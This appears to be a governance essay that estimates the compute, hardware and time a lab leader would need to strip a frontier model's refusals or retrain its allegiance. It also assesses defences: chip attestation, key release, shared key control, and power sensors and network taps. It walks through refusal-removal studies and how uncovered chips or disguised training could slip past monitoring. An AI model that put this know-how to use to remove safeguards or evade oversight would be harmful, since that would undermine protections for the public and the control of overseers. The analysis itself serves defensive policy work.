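Some developers try to make safeguards survive further training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the inventors of these defences often find they withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that in tests by other researchers the best last only several hundred training steps. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though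 so low a price is more realistic for small models than for frontier ones.

Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model has less to reveal once it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues consider this more promising, at least for whole fields of science. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes a leading experiment, arguing that the apparent resistance to tampering came from how the researchers represented the model's parameters, and that an unfiltered model can easily get the same resistance. The dispute matters less for a lab's own leader, who could probably still obtain whatever the lab had filtered out.

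The experiments in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) took about 8 to 9 hours for smaller models and 23 hours for a model with 24 billion parameters, on Blackwell workstation cards with 96 gigabytes of memory. These are presumably RTX PRO 6000 cards, whose workstation editions NVIDIA does not list as supporting confidential computing. Most of that time was spent generating and grading answers to check whether each change had worked. The changes generally reduced refusals less than those in earlier work did, so the times do not measure how long the most effective methods take.

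Removal also works on much larger models. Researchers have selectively removed refusals from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Results are less predictable at that size, and a model can lose some other abilities along with its refusals.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes such models and benefits if readers accept this argument. The argument is still sound for lone criminals, but it does not cover well-resourced actors such as a company or government that controls a frontier model.

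Tse and colleagues also note that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards. A regulator would therefore learn little from the size of a small training job, because an innocent job and a deliberate removal of safeguards could use the same amount of computing.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

The most thorough published test is in OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the company tried to find out how dangerous somebody could make the larger one, which has about 120 billion parameters. It first trained the model to stop refusing requests. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

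The first stage cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

The second stage achieved less. In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's o3, then a stronger closed model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the altered model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and to its use of web browsing.

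So the stage that used less compute, together with a browsing tool, produced most of the added danger. This is probably also true of other models that have already had extensive reinforcement learning, since a short extra run has less left to improve. But the finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 is weak evidence about frontier models in late 2026, which are far more capable even before anyone alters them.

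Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on GPU time. They do not report how many chip-hours their own training took, so the sum is an assumption about a determined attacker's budget, not a measure of what removing refusals costs. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

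A lab's leader may not need to remove a model's safeguards, because the lab may already have a version without them. In the same study, Wallace and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of o3, one without the usual refusals, for comparison, and they trained a similar version of the smaller o4-mini. A leader with access to such a version could copy it, with no extra computing needed to remove safeguards. Attestation of training jobs would not detect this, because there would be no new training job.

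### A trillion-parameter example

Suppose that no such version exists and the leader has to train one. The example model has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, about the same proportions as Kimi K2. A token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of an English word on average. Only part of the model is active because it consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and uses a few at a time.

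For each token, an active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. The total is therefore

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training on ten million tokens, about as much text as 75 long novels, takes 6 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^7, or about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit format. The table assumes that the chips achieve 40 per cent of their maximum, which *Dion3* (2026), a paper on faster training, calls typical for large models of this type on H100s.

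| Tokens | FLOP | A100-hours | Time on 32 A100s | Time on 200 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.9 × 10^18 | 4 | 8 minutes | 77 seconds |
| 1 billion | 1.9 × 10^20 | 430 | 13 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 | 4,300 | 6 days | 21 hours |

Training a model from scratch takes much more computing. Training A.X K2, another large language model, took about 70 days on 512 B200s, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). That is about 860,000 B200-hours, and a B200 performs about seven times as many operations per second as an A100. The billion-token job in the table would take less than a ten-thousandth as much computing.

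A model with fewer parameters can need more computation. A 70-billion-parameter model without experts uses every parameter for each token, so training it on ten million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, more than twice as many as in the trillion-parameter example.

But the trillion-parameter model needs far more memory. Its weights take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, and an A100 has at most 80 gigabytes. Twenty-five A100s could barely hold the weights, and 32 would leave some space for the computation.

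Updating every weight takes about eight times as much memory as storing the weights alone. A common method uses 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its latest correction, 4 for a more exact copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that steady the training. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes, or 200 A100s. The calculations for training on ten million tokens would take those 200 chips little more than a minute, so nearly all of them are needed only for their memory.

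Other methods need less memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a rule of about 8 bytes per parameter, which would lower the requirement to 100 A100s. A.X K2's developers kept at least 12 bytes per parameter, which implies at least 150. None of these figures includes the intermediate results that a model produces while it processes text, so 200 is a reasonable round number, but the actual requirement could be higher.

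Many fine-tuning jobs avoid most of this memory use by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The chips then have to hold the 2 terabytes of weights but hardly any of the other 14. Developers can also store weights in a more compact form. Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3 stores its 2.8 trillion parameters at about four bits each, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. In the same format, the weights in the example would take up half a terabyte and fit in one server with eight A100s. The A100 cannot calculate directly in that format, so the server would lose time converting the weights.

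### What a real run adds

Forty per cent efficiency is optimistic for a small job. *Dion3* assumes it for a carefully tuned cluster of 2,048 GPUs that processes 67 million tokens per step. With fewer tokens per step, chips are idle more of the time. In mixture-of-experts models, some experts also receive much more work than others, and traffic between machines takes a lot of time. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes both problems in running Kimi K2 on 128 H200s.

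Saving memory also takes time. The developers of A.X K2 threw away intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, which adds roughly a third to the arithmetic. In the two examples that *Dion3* works through, one stage of updating the weights takes 2 per cent of total training time in one and 17 per cent in the other.

The first attempt may also fail, or leave the model worse at other work. If efficiency were 10 per cent, recalculation added a third to the computing and the team needed five attempts, the total would rise about 27-fold. Ten million tokens would then take about 110 A100-hours, or three and a half hours on 32 A100s. A billion would take about 11,000 A100-hours, which is 15 days on 32 A100s or just over two days on 200.

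Skilled staff may be harder to find than chips. Fireworks AI, which sells fine-tuning by the token, says in *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* that tuning a frontier model is hard because it involves research, training software and GPU management, though the company has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty. A frontier lab already employs people who do this work, but anyone the leader asks for help could become a whistleblower.

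### From light removal to reinforcement learning

How much computing the leader needs depends on what the altered model is for. The table gives a range in A100-hours for each job on the trillion-parameter model.

| Job | Estimated A100-hours | How firm is the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Light removal of refusals | 4 to 110 | Fairly firm for mid-sized models, less so at a trillion parameters |
| Thorough retraining towards a new allegiance | 430 to 110,000 | Weak, because the amount of training needed is a guess |
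| Reinforcement learning with testing | About 5,000 to 16 million | Very weak, because the high end is an assumed budget |

Light removal makes a model answer requests that it would have refused. It takes between ten million training tokens, in good conditions, and 27 times as many. Published work on defences suggests that the lower half of this range is realistic. Three hundred training steps at the batch size that *Dion3* uses for a typical fine-tuning job would take about 39 million tokens, or half an hour on 32 A100s at 40 per cent efficiency. A defence that survived 5,000 steps would raise the time to about nine hours, which would not deter a lab.

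Giving a model a new allegiance is a larger change than removing its refusals. A model without refusals will help anyone who asks, whereas the leader may want one that reliably favours a particular person or group in many kinds of work. There is no good public estimate of how much compute this takes at frontier scale. The range assumes one billion tokens in good conditions at the low end and ten billion with the 27-fold increase at the high end. Even at the high end, 200 A100s would need only about 24 days. If the model reverted to its old behaviour in unfamiliar situations, the leader might need much more training or might never get a reliable result.

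Reinforcement learning takes more computing because the model has to write many answers and something has to grade them. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open software for running language models, trained a small add-on for Kimi K3 this way. In 12 hours, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 43.3 to 76.7 per cent. If the run used 64 B200s, a number chosen only for illustration, it would come to about 5,500 A100-hours. The experiment measured mathematical ability, not refusals, but it shows that half a day can be enough to change a model with nearly three times as many parameters as the one in the example.

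The high end comes from the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed, $1 million to $10 million. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100-hour, that buys 500,000 to 5 million H100-hours, equivalent to 1.6 to 16 million A100-hours. Two hundred A100s would need about 11 months to supply even the smallest of these amounts. But 0.1 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could supply it in 12 days, so the time needed on old chips would limit a frontier lab only if its newer chips were closely monitored.

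The hardware estimate for all three jobs should include testing. A leader who plans to rely on the altered model in secret needs to know that it still works, and will have no ordinary users to report faults. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, testing already took up most of the running time on small models.

### A100s, gaming cards and Ascend systems

The uncovered chips differ more in memory and chip-to-chip links than in raw speed. The table compares three sets of hardware for the trillion-parameter example.

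| | 200 A100s | Four RTX 4090 gaming cards in one machine | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on the chips | 16 terabytes | 96 gigabytes | About 49 terabytes |
| Links between chips | 600 gigabytes per second inside a server, much slower between servers | Ordinary expansion slots, about a tenth as fast | One closely linked system |
| Training software | Mature and widely used | Specialised, for small add-ons | Mature inside Huawei, thinner elsewhere |
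| Time for a billion tokens | About 2 hours | Probably months | About 36 minutes |

A100s are slower than newer GPUs but otherwise well suited to the work, and developers have trained large models on them for years. The *LLM360 K2* (2025) project, which is unrelated to Kimi K2, trained a 65-billion-parameter model from scratch on an A100 cluster. Its developers split the most communication-heavy part of the work only among GPUs in the same server, because links between servers are much slower. A trillion-parameter model needs at least four servers to hold its 16-bit weights, so some traffic has to cross those slower links, which makes the job less efficient but does not prevent it.

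A model can also be trained on chips with too little memory to hold it. In 2021 *ZeRO-Infinity* showed how to keep most of what training has to store in a computer's ordinary memory and disks instead. It reported training models of up to 20 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs that predate the H100 and its attestation features. Each GPU ran at up to 49 trillion FLOP per second, falling to 43 trillion for the 10-trillion-parameter model and 34 trillion for the 20-trillion-parameter one. At that last model's ratio of parameters to chips, a trillion-parameter model would need about 26 GPUs instead of 200, and training on a billion tokens would take two or three days.

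Gaming cards depend on this approach much more. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so updating every weight within the cards' own memory would take about 670 of them. KTransformers, an open-source project, keeps most of the model in ordinary memory and lets the main processor do part of the calculation. Its developers used two to four RTX 4090s to fine-tune a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by training an add-on. They report adapting models within hours for tasks such as changing the tone of a translation. They list the requirements as 70 gigabytes of GPU memory and 1.3 terabytes of ordinary memory, which is two bytes per parameter. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would need about 2 terabytes of ordinary memory, which is a lot for one server but can be bought.

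Such a machine is slow. When KTransformers ran a DeepSeek model on eight L20s, which are data-centre cards from the same generation as the RTX 4090, it processed 228 tokens per second in total. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token. At a third of that speed, training on ten million tokens would take a day and a half, and training on a billion would take five months. Training processes text in larger blocks than answering questions does, so the true speed could be a good deal higher, but thorough retraining would be practical only if it were many times higher.

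The same test shows why these machines are poorly suited to reinforcement learning. The model generated about 88 tokens per second while handling eight requests at once. Reinforcement learning could easily require 100 million tokens of answers, which would take 13 days to generate at that rate, before any grading or training.

Ascend systems, by contrast, have plenty of memory and fast links but fewer outside users. The 910C is generally reported to have 128 gigabytes of memory, so one CloudMatrix 384 could hold the 16 terabytes about three times over. The 36 minutes in the table is calculated at 30 per cent of the system's theoretical speed, the share Huawei reached with Pangu Ultra MoE. The older 910A is a much poorer choice, because updating every weight would take 500 chips.

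Software for other companies' models on Ascend is improving but still limited. The Qwen3 models that VeOmni lists for Ascend are far smaller than the model in the example. KTransformers has added support for fine-tuning very large models and, separately, initial support for Ascend, with a guide for DeepSeek-R1. A lab that had built its model on NVIDIA GPUs or TPUs would first have to adapt its code and check that the model gave the same answers on the new chips. This could be more work for a small, secretive group than the training itself.

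### Training across slow connections

A leader without enough chips in one place might try to combine groups of chips in several places. Whether this works depends on how much data the groups have to exchange at each step.

In the simplest arrangement, every site holds its own copy of the weights, trains on different text and shares its corrections with the others. A full set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. An add-on with a billion parameters, which is large for an add-on, produces only 2 gigabytes. The table shows how long one exchange would take over a single connection at full speed.

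| Connection | All the weights (2 terabytes) | An add-on (2 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast data-centre network, 400 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| Good office internet, 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 16 seconds |

Training on ten million tokens would take about 76 steps of the size used in *Dion3*'s fine-tuning example. Over the office connection, the exchanges alone would take two weeks for all the weights and about 20 minutes for the add-on. A slow connection would therefore seriously hinder thorough retraining but barely affect light removal. Each site would still need enough memory for its own copy of the model, so this arrangement saves time but does little for someone short of memory.

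Splitting one copy of the model between sites is harder, because intermediate results must cross the connection repeatedly within each step. A.X K2's developers avoided this problem even inside a data centre by keeping traffic between the model's experts within groups of eight GPUs that share NVIDIA's fastest links, although the cluster had 512 GPUs.

Engineers can also reduce the traffic. In 2026, *Dion3* cut the data exchanged in the update stage from 6.4 to 1.6 gigabytes on a 7-billion-parameter model spread over four GPUs. That test used fast links inside one machine, with a minimum delay of about 25 microseconds per exchange. The delay between cities is typically hundreds of times longer. None of these experiments fine-tuned a trillion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, so the estimates for that case rest on arithmetic alone.

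Earlier policy work raised a different concern about slow connections. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Among other remedies, they proposed limiting the data that can flow in and out of each group of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an outside connection that is fast enough for answering users but too slow for sharing corrections.

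This would do little to prevent the removal of safeguards, because the whole job can fit inside the group. A group of 128 A100s has about 10 terabytes of memory, five times what the weights need. A group of 128 H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, has 18 terabytes, enough to update every weight by the 16-byte method. The leader would only have to bring in the training text, which takes up about 40 megabytes for ten million tokens.

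### Which work could move to which chips

A hidden group of 200 A100s, which has the computing power of only about 64 H100s, could do both the light removal and most versions of the thorough retraining. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites reliably detect at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 150 times as many. The A100s could also do short runs of reinforcement learning with an add-on, but a campaign as large as the one Wallace and colleagues had in mind would need thousands of them, or most of a year.

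Gaming cards could handle light removal of safeguards and some spot checks of the result. For a model with tens of billions of parameters, a few cards might be enough for somewhat more. Thoroughly retraining a trillion-parameter model would take either months or hundreds of poorly connected cards, and anyone who could assemble that many could probably find A100s instead.

Ascend systems could in principle do all three jobs, including large-scale reinforcement learning. The Chinese government, or a Chinese company that already runs its models on Ascend, would not have to move the model or the chips, because the model is already in the same place as chips that attestation does not cover. An American lab would have little reason to use Ascend while it had A100s, or newer GPUs with confidential mode switched off.

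Chips scattered over slow connections are most useful for writing and grading answers, which makes up much of the work in reinforcement learning. Each machine can do this separately if it has enough memory to run the model. One well-connected site would handle updates to all the weights, and for the trillion-parameter example it could be as small as 25 servers.

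## Can attested chips stop weights from leaving and altered weights from returning?

To retrain a model on 200 old A100s, someone must first load its weights onto them. One proposal is therefore to secure the weights instead of accounting for every chip. The developer keeps the weights encrypted, and a separate system releases the key only to machines that pass attestation. This defends well against thieves, but it does little to restrain a leader who controls the key, unless other people must also agree to release it.

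### From encrypted file to running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out a design for this.

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and puts them in ordinary storage. The key goes to a key service, which holds keys and lets others use them only under a written policy.
2. A program starts in a protected area on the machine that will run the model. The hardware signs an attestation report, which includes a temporary public key for that program.
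3. The key service checks the report against its policy, which can specify the approved program and the hardware it must run on.
4. If the report passes, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only that program can read it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.

The last step depends on the program as much as on the chip, because a badly written program could send the decrypted weights elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the program's source code. Each party could also build the program from that code and check that the result matches the program in use.

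Baker and colleagues describe the same mechanism in general form. Several parties read a program's code, then share encrypted data with that program on specific hardware. The main use they describe is letting a verifier test a model without being able to steal it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the more ambitious version. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all the data going in and out. The second processor would encrypt a model's weights before they left the device, possibly so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. Petrie and colleagues concede that determined groups will always find some computing power outside such a scheme. But if frontier models could never leave the approved devices, the scheme could still control how people used them.

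*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, proposes selling such chips abroad together with models that run only on them. It also proposes a three-year research programme, costing about $30 million, to develop the technology until industry could take over. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with this hardware built in would then need 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when a manufacturer starts work, to displace other chips in frontier development.

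### What companies have announced

Key release on existing hardware is much closer to ordinary use. NVIDIA says that in its software for confidential containers, a key service releases the decryption key only after remote attestation. The company also publishes a design for installing a proprietary model in a customer's own data centre, and says the model's provider "retains exclusive control of model weights". The Chinese news outlet 界面新闻 reports in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) that NVIDIA added a Confidential Bare Metal option on 21 October 2026, aimed at frontier developers that rent whole machines.

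Other companies use similar technology mainly to protect their customers' data. The Canadian developer Cohere added encryption to its Model Vault service in September 2026 so neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read what customers send. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the software so auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. The service runs on NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Gloria Z notes that Apple, WhatsApp and Google also run similar private AI services.

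The company OPAQUE has proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. But its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, according to Pogorelec (2026), *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

Anthropic's post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanied the 2025 paper, describes the company's own plans and calls the work early research. A small trusted program would decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerator, and it would accept only code that several engineers had reviewed. Anthropic chose this design because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing. The company would rely on its cloud providers for physical security.

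In that design, the key goes to a host computer that attests, but the accelerator may not attest. If the key service accepted only accelerators with documented attestation, Anthropic could not run its models on its TPUs or Amazon chips.

### The leader who holds the key

All these systems leave the model's owner in control of the weights, which is a problem when the owner is the one being checked.

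Of the three places Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider for the key service, the most convenient is the cloud provider's own service, under the lab's account. They warn that an intruder who took over the administrator's account could edit the policy and then decrypt the weights. A leader could do the same without breaking in, because the administrator works for the leader.

The lab could instead run the key service on its own machine. That protects the lab from a dishonest cloud provider, but not from the leader, who controls the machine.

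In the third arrangement, the key service runs inside the protected area, and the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic connect this option with the two highest security levels in a RAND report on protecting weights. Those levels are meant for models with dangerous capabilities, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of such a model might want to lock itself out of the weights. Nobody could read the key, but somebody would still decide which programs may use it. If the leader could approve a program that trains the model further, the key service would release the key to that program, and every attestation report would be genuine.

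A policy that allowed no training programs would avoid this problem, but no lab could work under it. Developers constantly fine-tune, test and study their models, which requires access to the weights. The key service can at least log every key it releases, and for the riskiest models it can stay offline until somebody needs it. The log is a useful check on the leader only if it also goes to someone the leader cannot command.

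### Copies from before the lock

Training normally takes place outside a protected area, so unencrypted weights exist before the scheme begins. The lab can promise to destroy them after making the encrypted version, but nobody can prove that it has, because a copy of even a trillion-parameter model fits on a single disk. Even an honest lab could overlook old backups.

The alternative is to train the model in a protected area from the start. This is hard on existing hardware because a frontier training run is far too big for one protected area, and confidential mode slows training by a tenth or more even on a single machine. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent with strong support from leadership. A leader who wants to avoid being checked is unlikely to give that support.

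Old copies become less valuable as better models replace them. If a lab began training all its new models in protected areas in 2028, a copy of its 2027 model might be well behind by 2030. That would matter if the leader wanted the most capable model available, but not if the 2027 model could already do what the leader wanted.

Key release also has to work every time. A monitoring scheme may later catch something it missed, but once an unencrypted copy of the weights gets out, it stays out. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. If a lab has 10,000 approved chips, one exploitable chip could be enough to release the weights, and the lab's leader has physical access to every chip.

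The scheme can do nothing about open-weight models, because anyone may already have a copy. Such models no longer need a data centre either. According to *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026), a cluster of eight DGX Spark desktop computers, which lack confidential computing, can now run what NVIDIA calls frontier-class models, such as Muse Spark Open.

### Sharing control of the key

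A lab could give up sole control by splitting the key among several holders, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to use it. For example, the lab, its cloud provider, a national regulator, an auditor and a foreign regulator could each hold a share. Any three of them could release the key, but two holders pooling their shares would learn nothing about it.

Existing proposals include parts of this idea. Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the trusted code and run independent key services. Under Petrie and colleagues' scheme, the power to set a chip's rules could belong to anyone from its owner to a group of states acting by quorum. Petrie and Aarne would accept changes to those rules only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance approved.

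Choosing the numbers involves a trade-off. In the table, the leader controls one holder, and each holder's computer is offline 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Holders needed | Others the leader must win over | Refusals that block a release | Time per year when no release is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | None | 1 | 3.7 days |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.6 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 minutes |
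| 5 of 5 | 4 | 1 | 18 days |

Requiring all five holders gives the strongest protection against a dishonest leader, but any one of them could then shut the lab down. Requiring three of the five is more practical. An outage would also matter less than it appears from the table, since a machine that already has the key can keep running the model until it restarts.

Human review would be the slow part. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a well-designed program for running models can work with many models and rarely needs to change. Training code changes all the time, so if outside holders had to read each new version, a lab's researchers could wait days to start work they can now start immediately.

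Approving one general training program for the lab to use with any data would save the holders time but defeat the purpose of requiring approval, because the same program that trains a model to write better code can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The holders would have to look at the training data or test the finished model before letting anyone use it.

This would require a lab to give up some secrecy. Its training code and data are among its most valuable secrets, and the key holders would also learn when the lab starts its models and on how many machines. Petrie and colleagues suggest that when records need human analysis, a verifier's representative could read them in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. An AI agent might eventually do this job and report only its conclusion.

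Governments are a harder case than companies. A government may be able to order every holder in its own country to cooperate, so enough holders would have to be abroad to block a release. Those foreign holders could then prevent the government from starting its own model. Few governments would accept this for a model they used in defence, except perhaps under a treaty that bound their rivals in the same way.

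### How many chips do the altered copies need?

If the leader gets the weights out anyway, removing the safeguards may take only a few dozen A100s. But running a great many copies of the altered model may require the large data centres that attestation covers best.

Here a copy means one continuous stream of work, such as an AI agent writing a program. Many copies can share one set of weights on the same chips. Each copy writes 10 tokens per second, or about 450 words a minute. The model is the trillion-parameter example from the previous section, which uses 32 billion parameters for each token.

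In one test, KTransformers reached 88 tokens per second on eight L20 cards with eight requests at once, or 11 tokens per second per request. That works out to roughly one card per copy. The software suits people with few GPUs, so this is a slow way to run thousands of copies.

A cluster that keeps the whole model in GPU memory can do far better. Writing one token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so

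copies per chip = (*e* × peak FLOP per second) / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

where *e* is the share of the chip's peak speed that it achieves. Chips that write text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so *e* is low. The table assumes 5 per cent, which gives about 24 copies per A100.

| Simultaneous copies | L20 cards, at KTransformers' measured speed | A100s, estimated | The A100s in H100-equivalents |
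|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 410 | 130 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 million | 41,000 | 13,000 |

The 32 A100s in the first row are needed to hold the weights. Their arithmetic throughput alone could support several hundred copies. The estimates in the other rows could easily be too low. At 1 per cent efficiency, a million copies would need 205,000 A100s, or about 66,000 H100-equivalents. Agents that read long documents would need still more.

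Even so, a small hidden site could run 10,000 copies on about 50 old servers, or 260 at the lower efficiency. Because the copies never stop, they would work as many hours as 42,000 people working 40 hours a week.

Serving the public also takes fewer copies than there are users, because most users are idle most of the time. If each user receives 10,000 tokens a day, one copy can serve 86 people. Ten million users would need about 116,000 copies on average, and more at busy times. The average number would run on 4,700 A100s at 5 per cent efficiency.

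A million copies would be difficult to run on leftover hardware. They would need 13,000 to 66,000 H100-equivalents, housed either at a site large enough for satellites to detect reliably or at many smaller ones. But a frontier lab already has such sites, and this amount is only 0.7 to 3.8 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### Would a covered data centre notice?

Key release does not stop altered weights from returning. It controls who can decrypt the weights, but an ordinary chip will run any unencrypted weights that its operator loads. To keep altered copies out, the chips would have to block unapproved models, or trusted software would have to report every model the chips ran.

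Baker and colleagues say that making the first kind of chip tamper-proof is still a major technical challenge. For the second option, an outside verifier could check the hashes recorded by attested software against a list of approved models. A changed hash shows that the weights differ, but not whether the difference is harmful.

This would work best on the machines that serve a lab's public products. They run a small number of released models, so an unfamiliar hash would stand out. If a leader secretly replaced the model behind a popular chatbot, a verifier with a list of the released models' hashes could detect the change at the next check. To avoid that, the leader would first have to get the altered model onto the list, which would mean getting it past whoever tests new releases.

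Research clusters are much harder to check this way because their users create new versions of models every day, so an altered copy would be one unfamiliar hash among many. Cloud data centres are similarly hard to check because their customers run open-weight models and private versions that no regulator has approved. A verifier could require an explanation only for models running on more than a set number of chips. On the estimates above, a limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents would catch a million copies on one cluster but miss 10,000 copies.

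### Harms that need only a few copies

For some purposes, the leader may need fewer than 100 copies. One is enough to answer questions about making a biological weapon. A few dozen could look for weaknesses in a rival's computer systems or help a small group plan to seize power. A hundred copies would write 86 million tokens a day, far more than such a group could read.

Surveillance would need fewer chips than it might seem, because a model can read text in large blocks, which takes less chip time than writing. To read 2,000 tokens of private messages a day from each of 50 million people, a government running the altered model at 20 per cent efficiency would need about 1,200 A100s, or 380 H100-equivalents. A smaller model could do the first sorting with far fewer chips.

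The need for large data centres is a stronger obstacle when a leader wants the altered model to replace most of a state's officials or do the work of an entire research industry. Those uses could require millions of copies that work quickly and process a lot of text. They would also be hard to hide because many people would see the model's work or lose their jobs to it.

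## Can chips that cannot attest be monitored from outside?

An A100 cannot sign a report of its work, but it has to draw power to do that work, and in a large job it also has to exchange data with other chips. Off-chip monitoring measures this activity with separate devices. Baker and colleagues describe two main kinds, analogue sensors and network taps. Neither needs a key in the chip, special firmware or confidential mode, so a verifier could add them to hardware already in use and would not have to trust Huawei's keys.

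### Sensors, taps and re-running

A sensor measures a physical quantity, usually electric power or current. A technician can put a power meter on the supply to a building, a rack or a server, or clamp a current probe around the cable that feeds a single card.

Different kinds of work leave different patterns in these measurements. During training, chips process some text, calculate how to adjust the weights, and then apply the adjustments. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found the last stage, which does not occur during inference, especially easy to recognise. It mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the GPU briefly draws much less power.

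A network tap copies a random sample of the data that passes between chips, servers or racks, and the verifier checks whether the sample fits the declared work. The tap can keep only a sample because a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. The taps have to be inside the data centre because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the internal network.

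Engineers could add taps between servers without changing the chips. Tapping the links between chips in the same server is much harder because it requires modifying some of the fastest and most proprietary parts, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose is an ambitious version of the same idea. Taps are useless on encrypted traffic unless the verifier's equipment has the keys. Even when the traffic is readable, showing from samples that a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

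Sensors and taps need a declaration to compare their measurements with, and the verifier has to check that the declaration is true. It can do this by re-running a sample of the work. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals. The verifier picks two consecutive copies at random, repeats the training between them on machines it trusts, and checks whether it gets roughly the same result. For inference, it repeats a random sample of requests.

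Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on small clusters that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and run the machines, while the operator would control what information left the building. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. An operator might also forge records that pass the comparison. Researchers have proposed tests for known kinds of forgery, but it is unclear which would be sufficient.

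Re-running the declared work can show that it took place. Sensor readings must then show that the chips had little capacity left for other work.

### What a current probe can recognise

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 NVL. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and of 25 jobs unrelated to AI. A program trained on labelled examples distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in those examples. The examples of training included runs that updated every weight and runs that trained a small add-on, so the method can recognise fine-tuning.

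Four tested ways of disguising training as inference slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. The detection program was tested on each disguise after learning from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised that last figure to at least 98 per cent.

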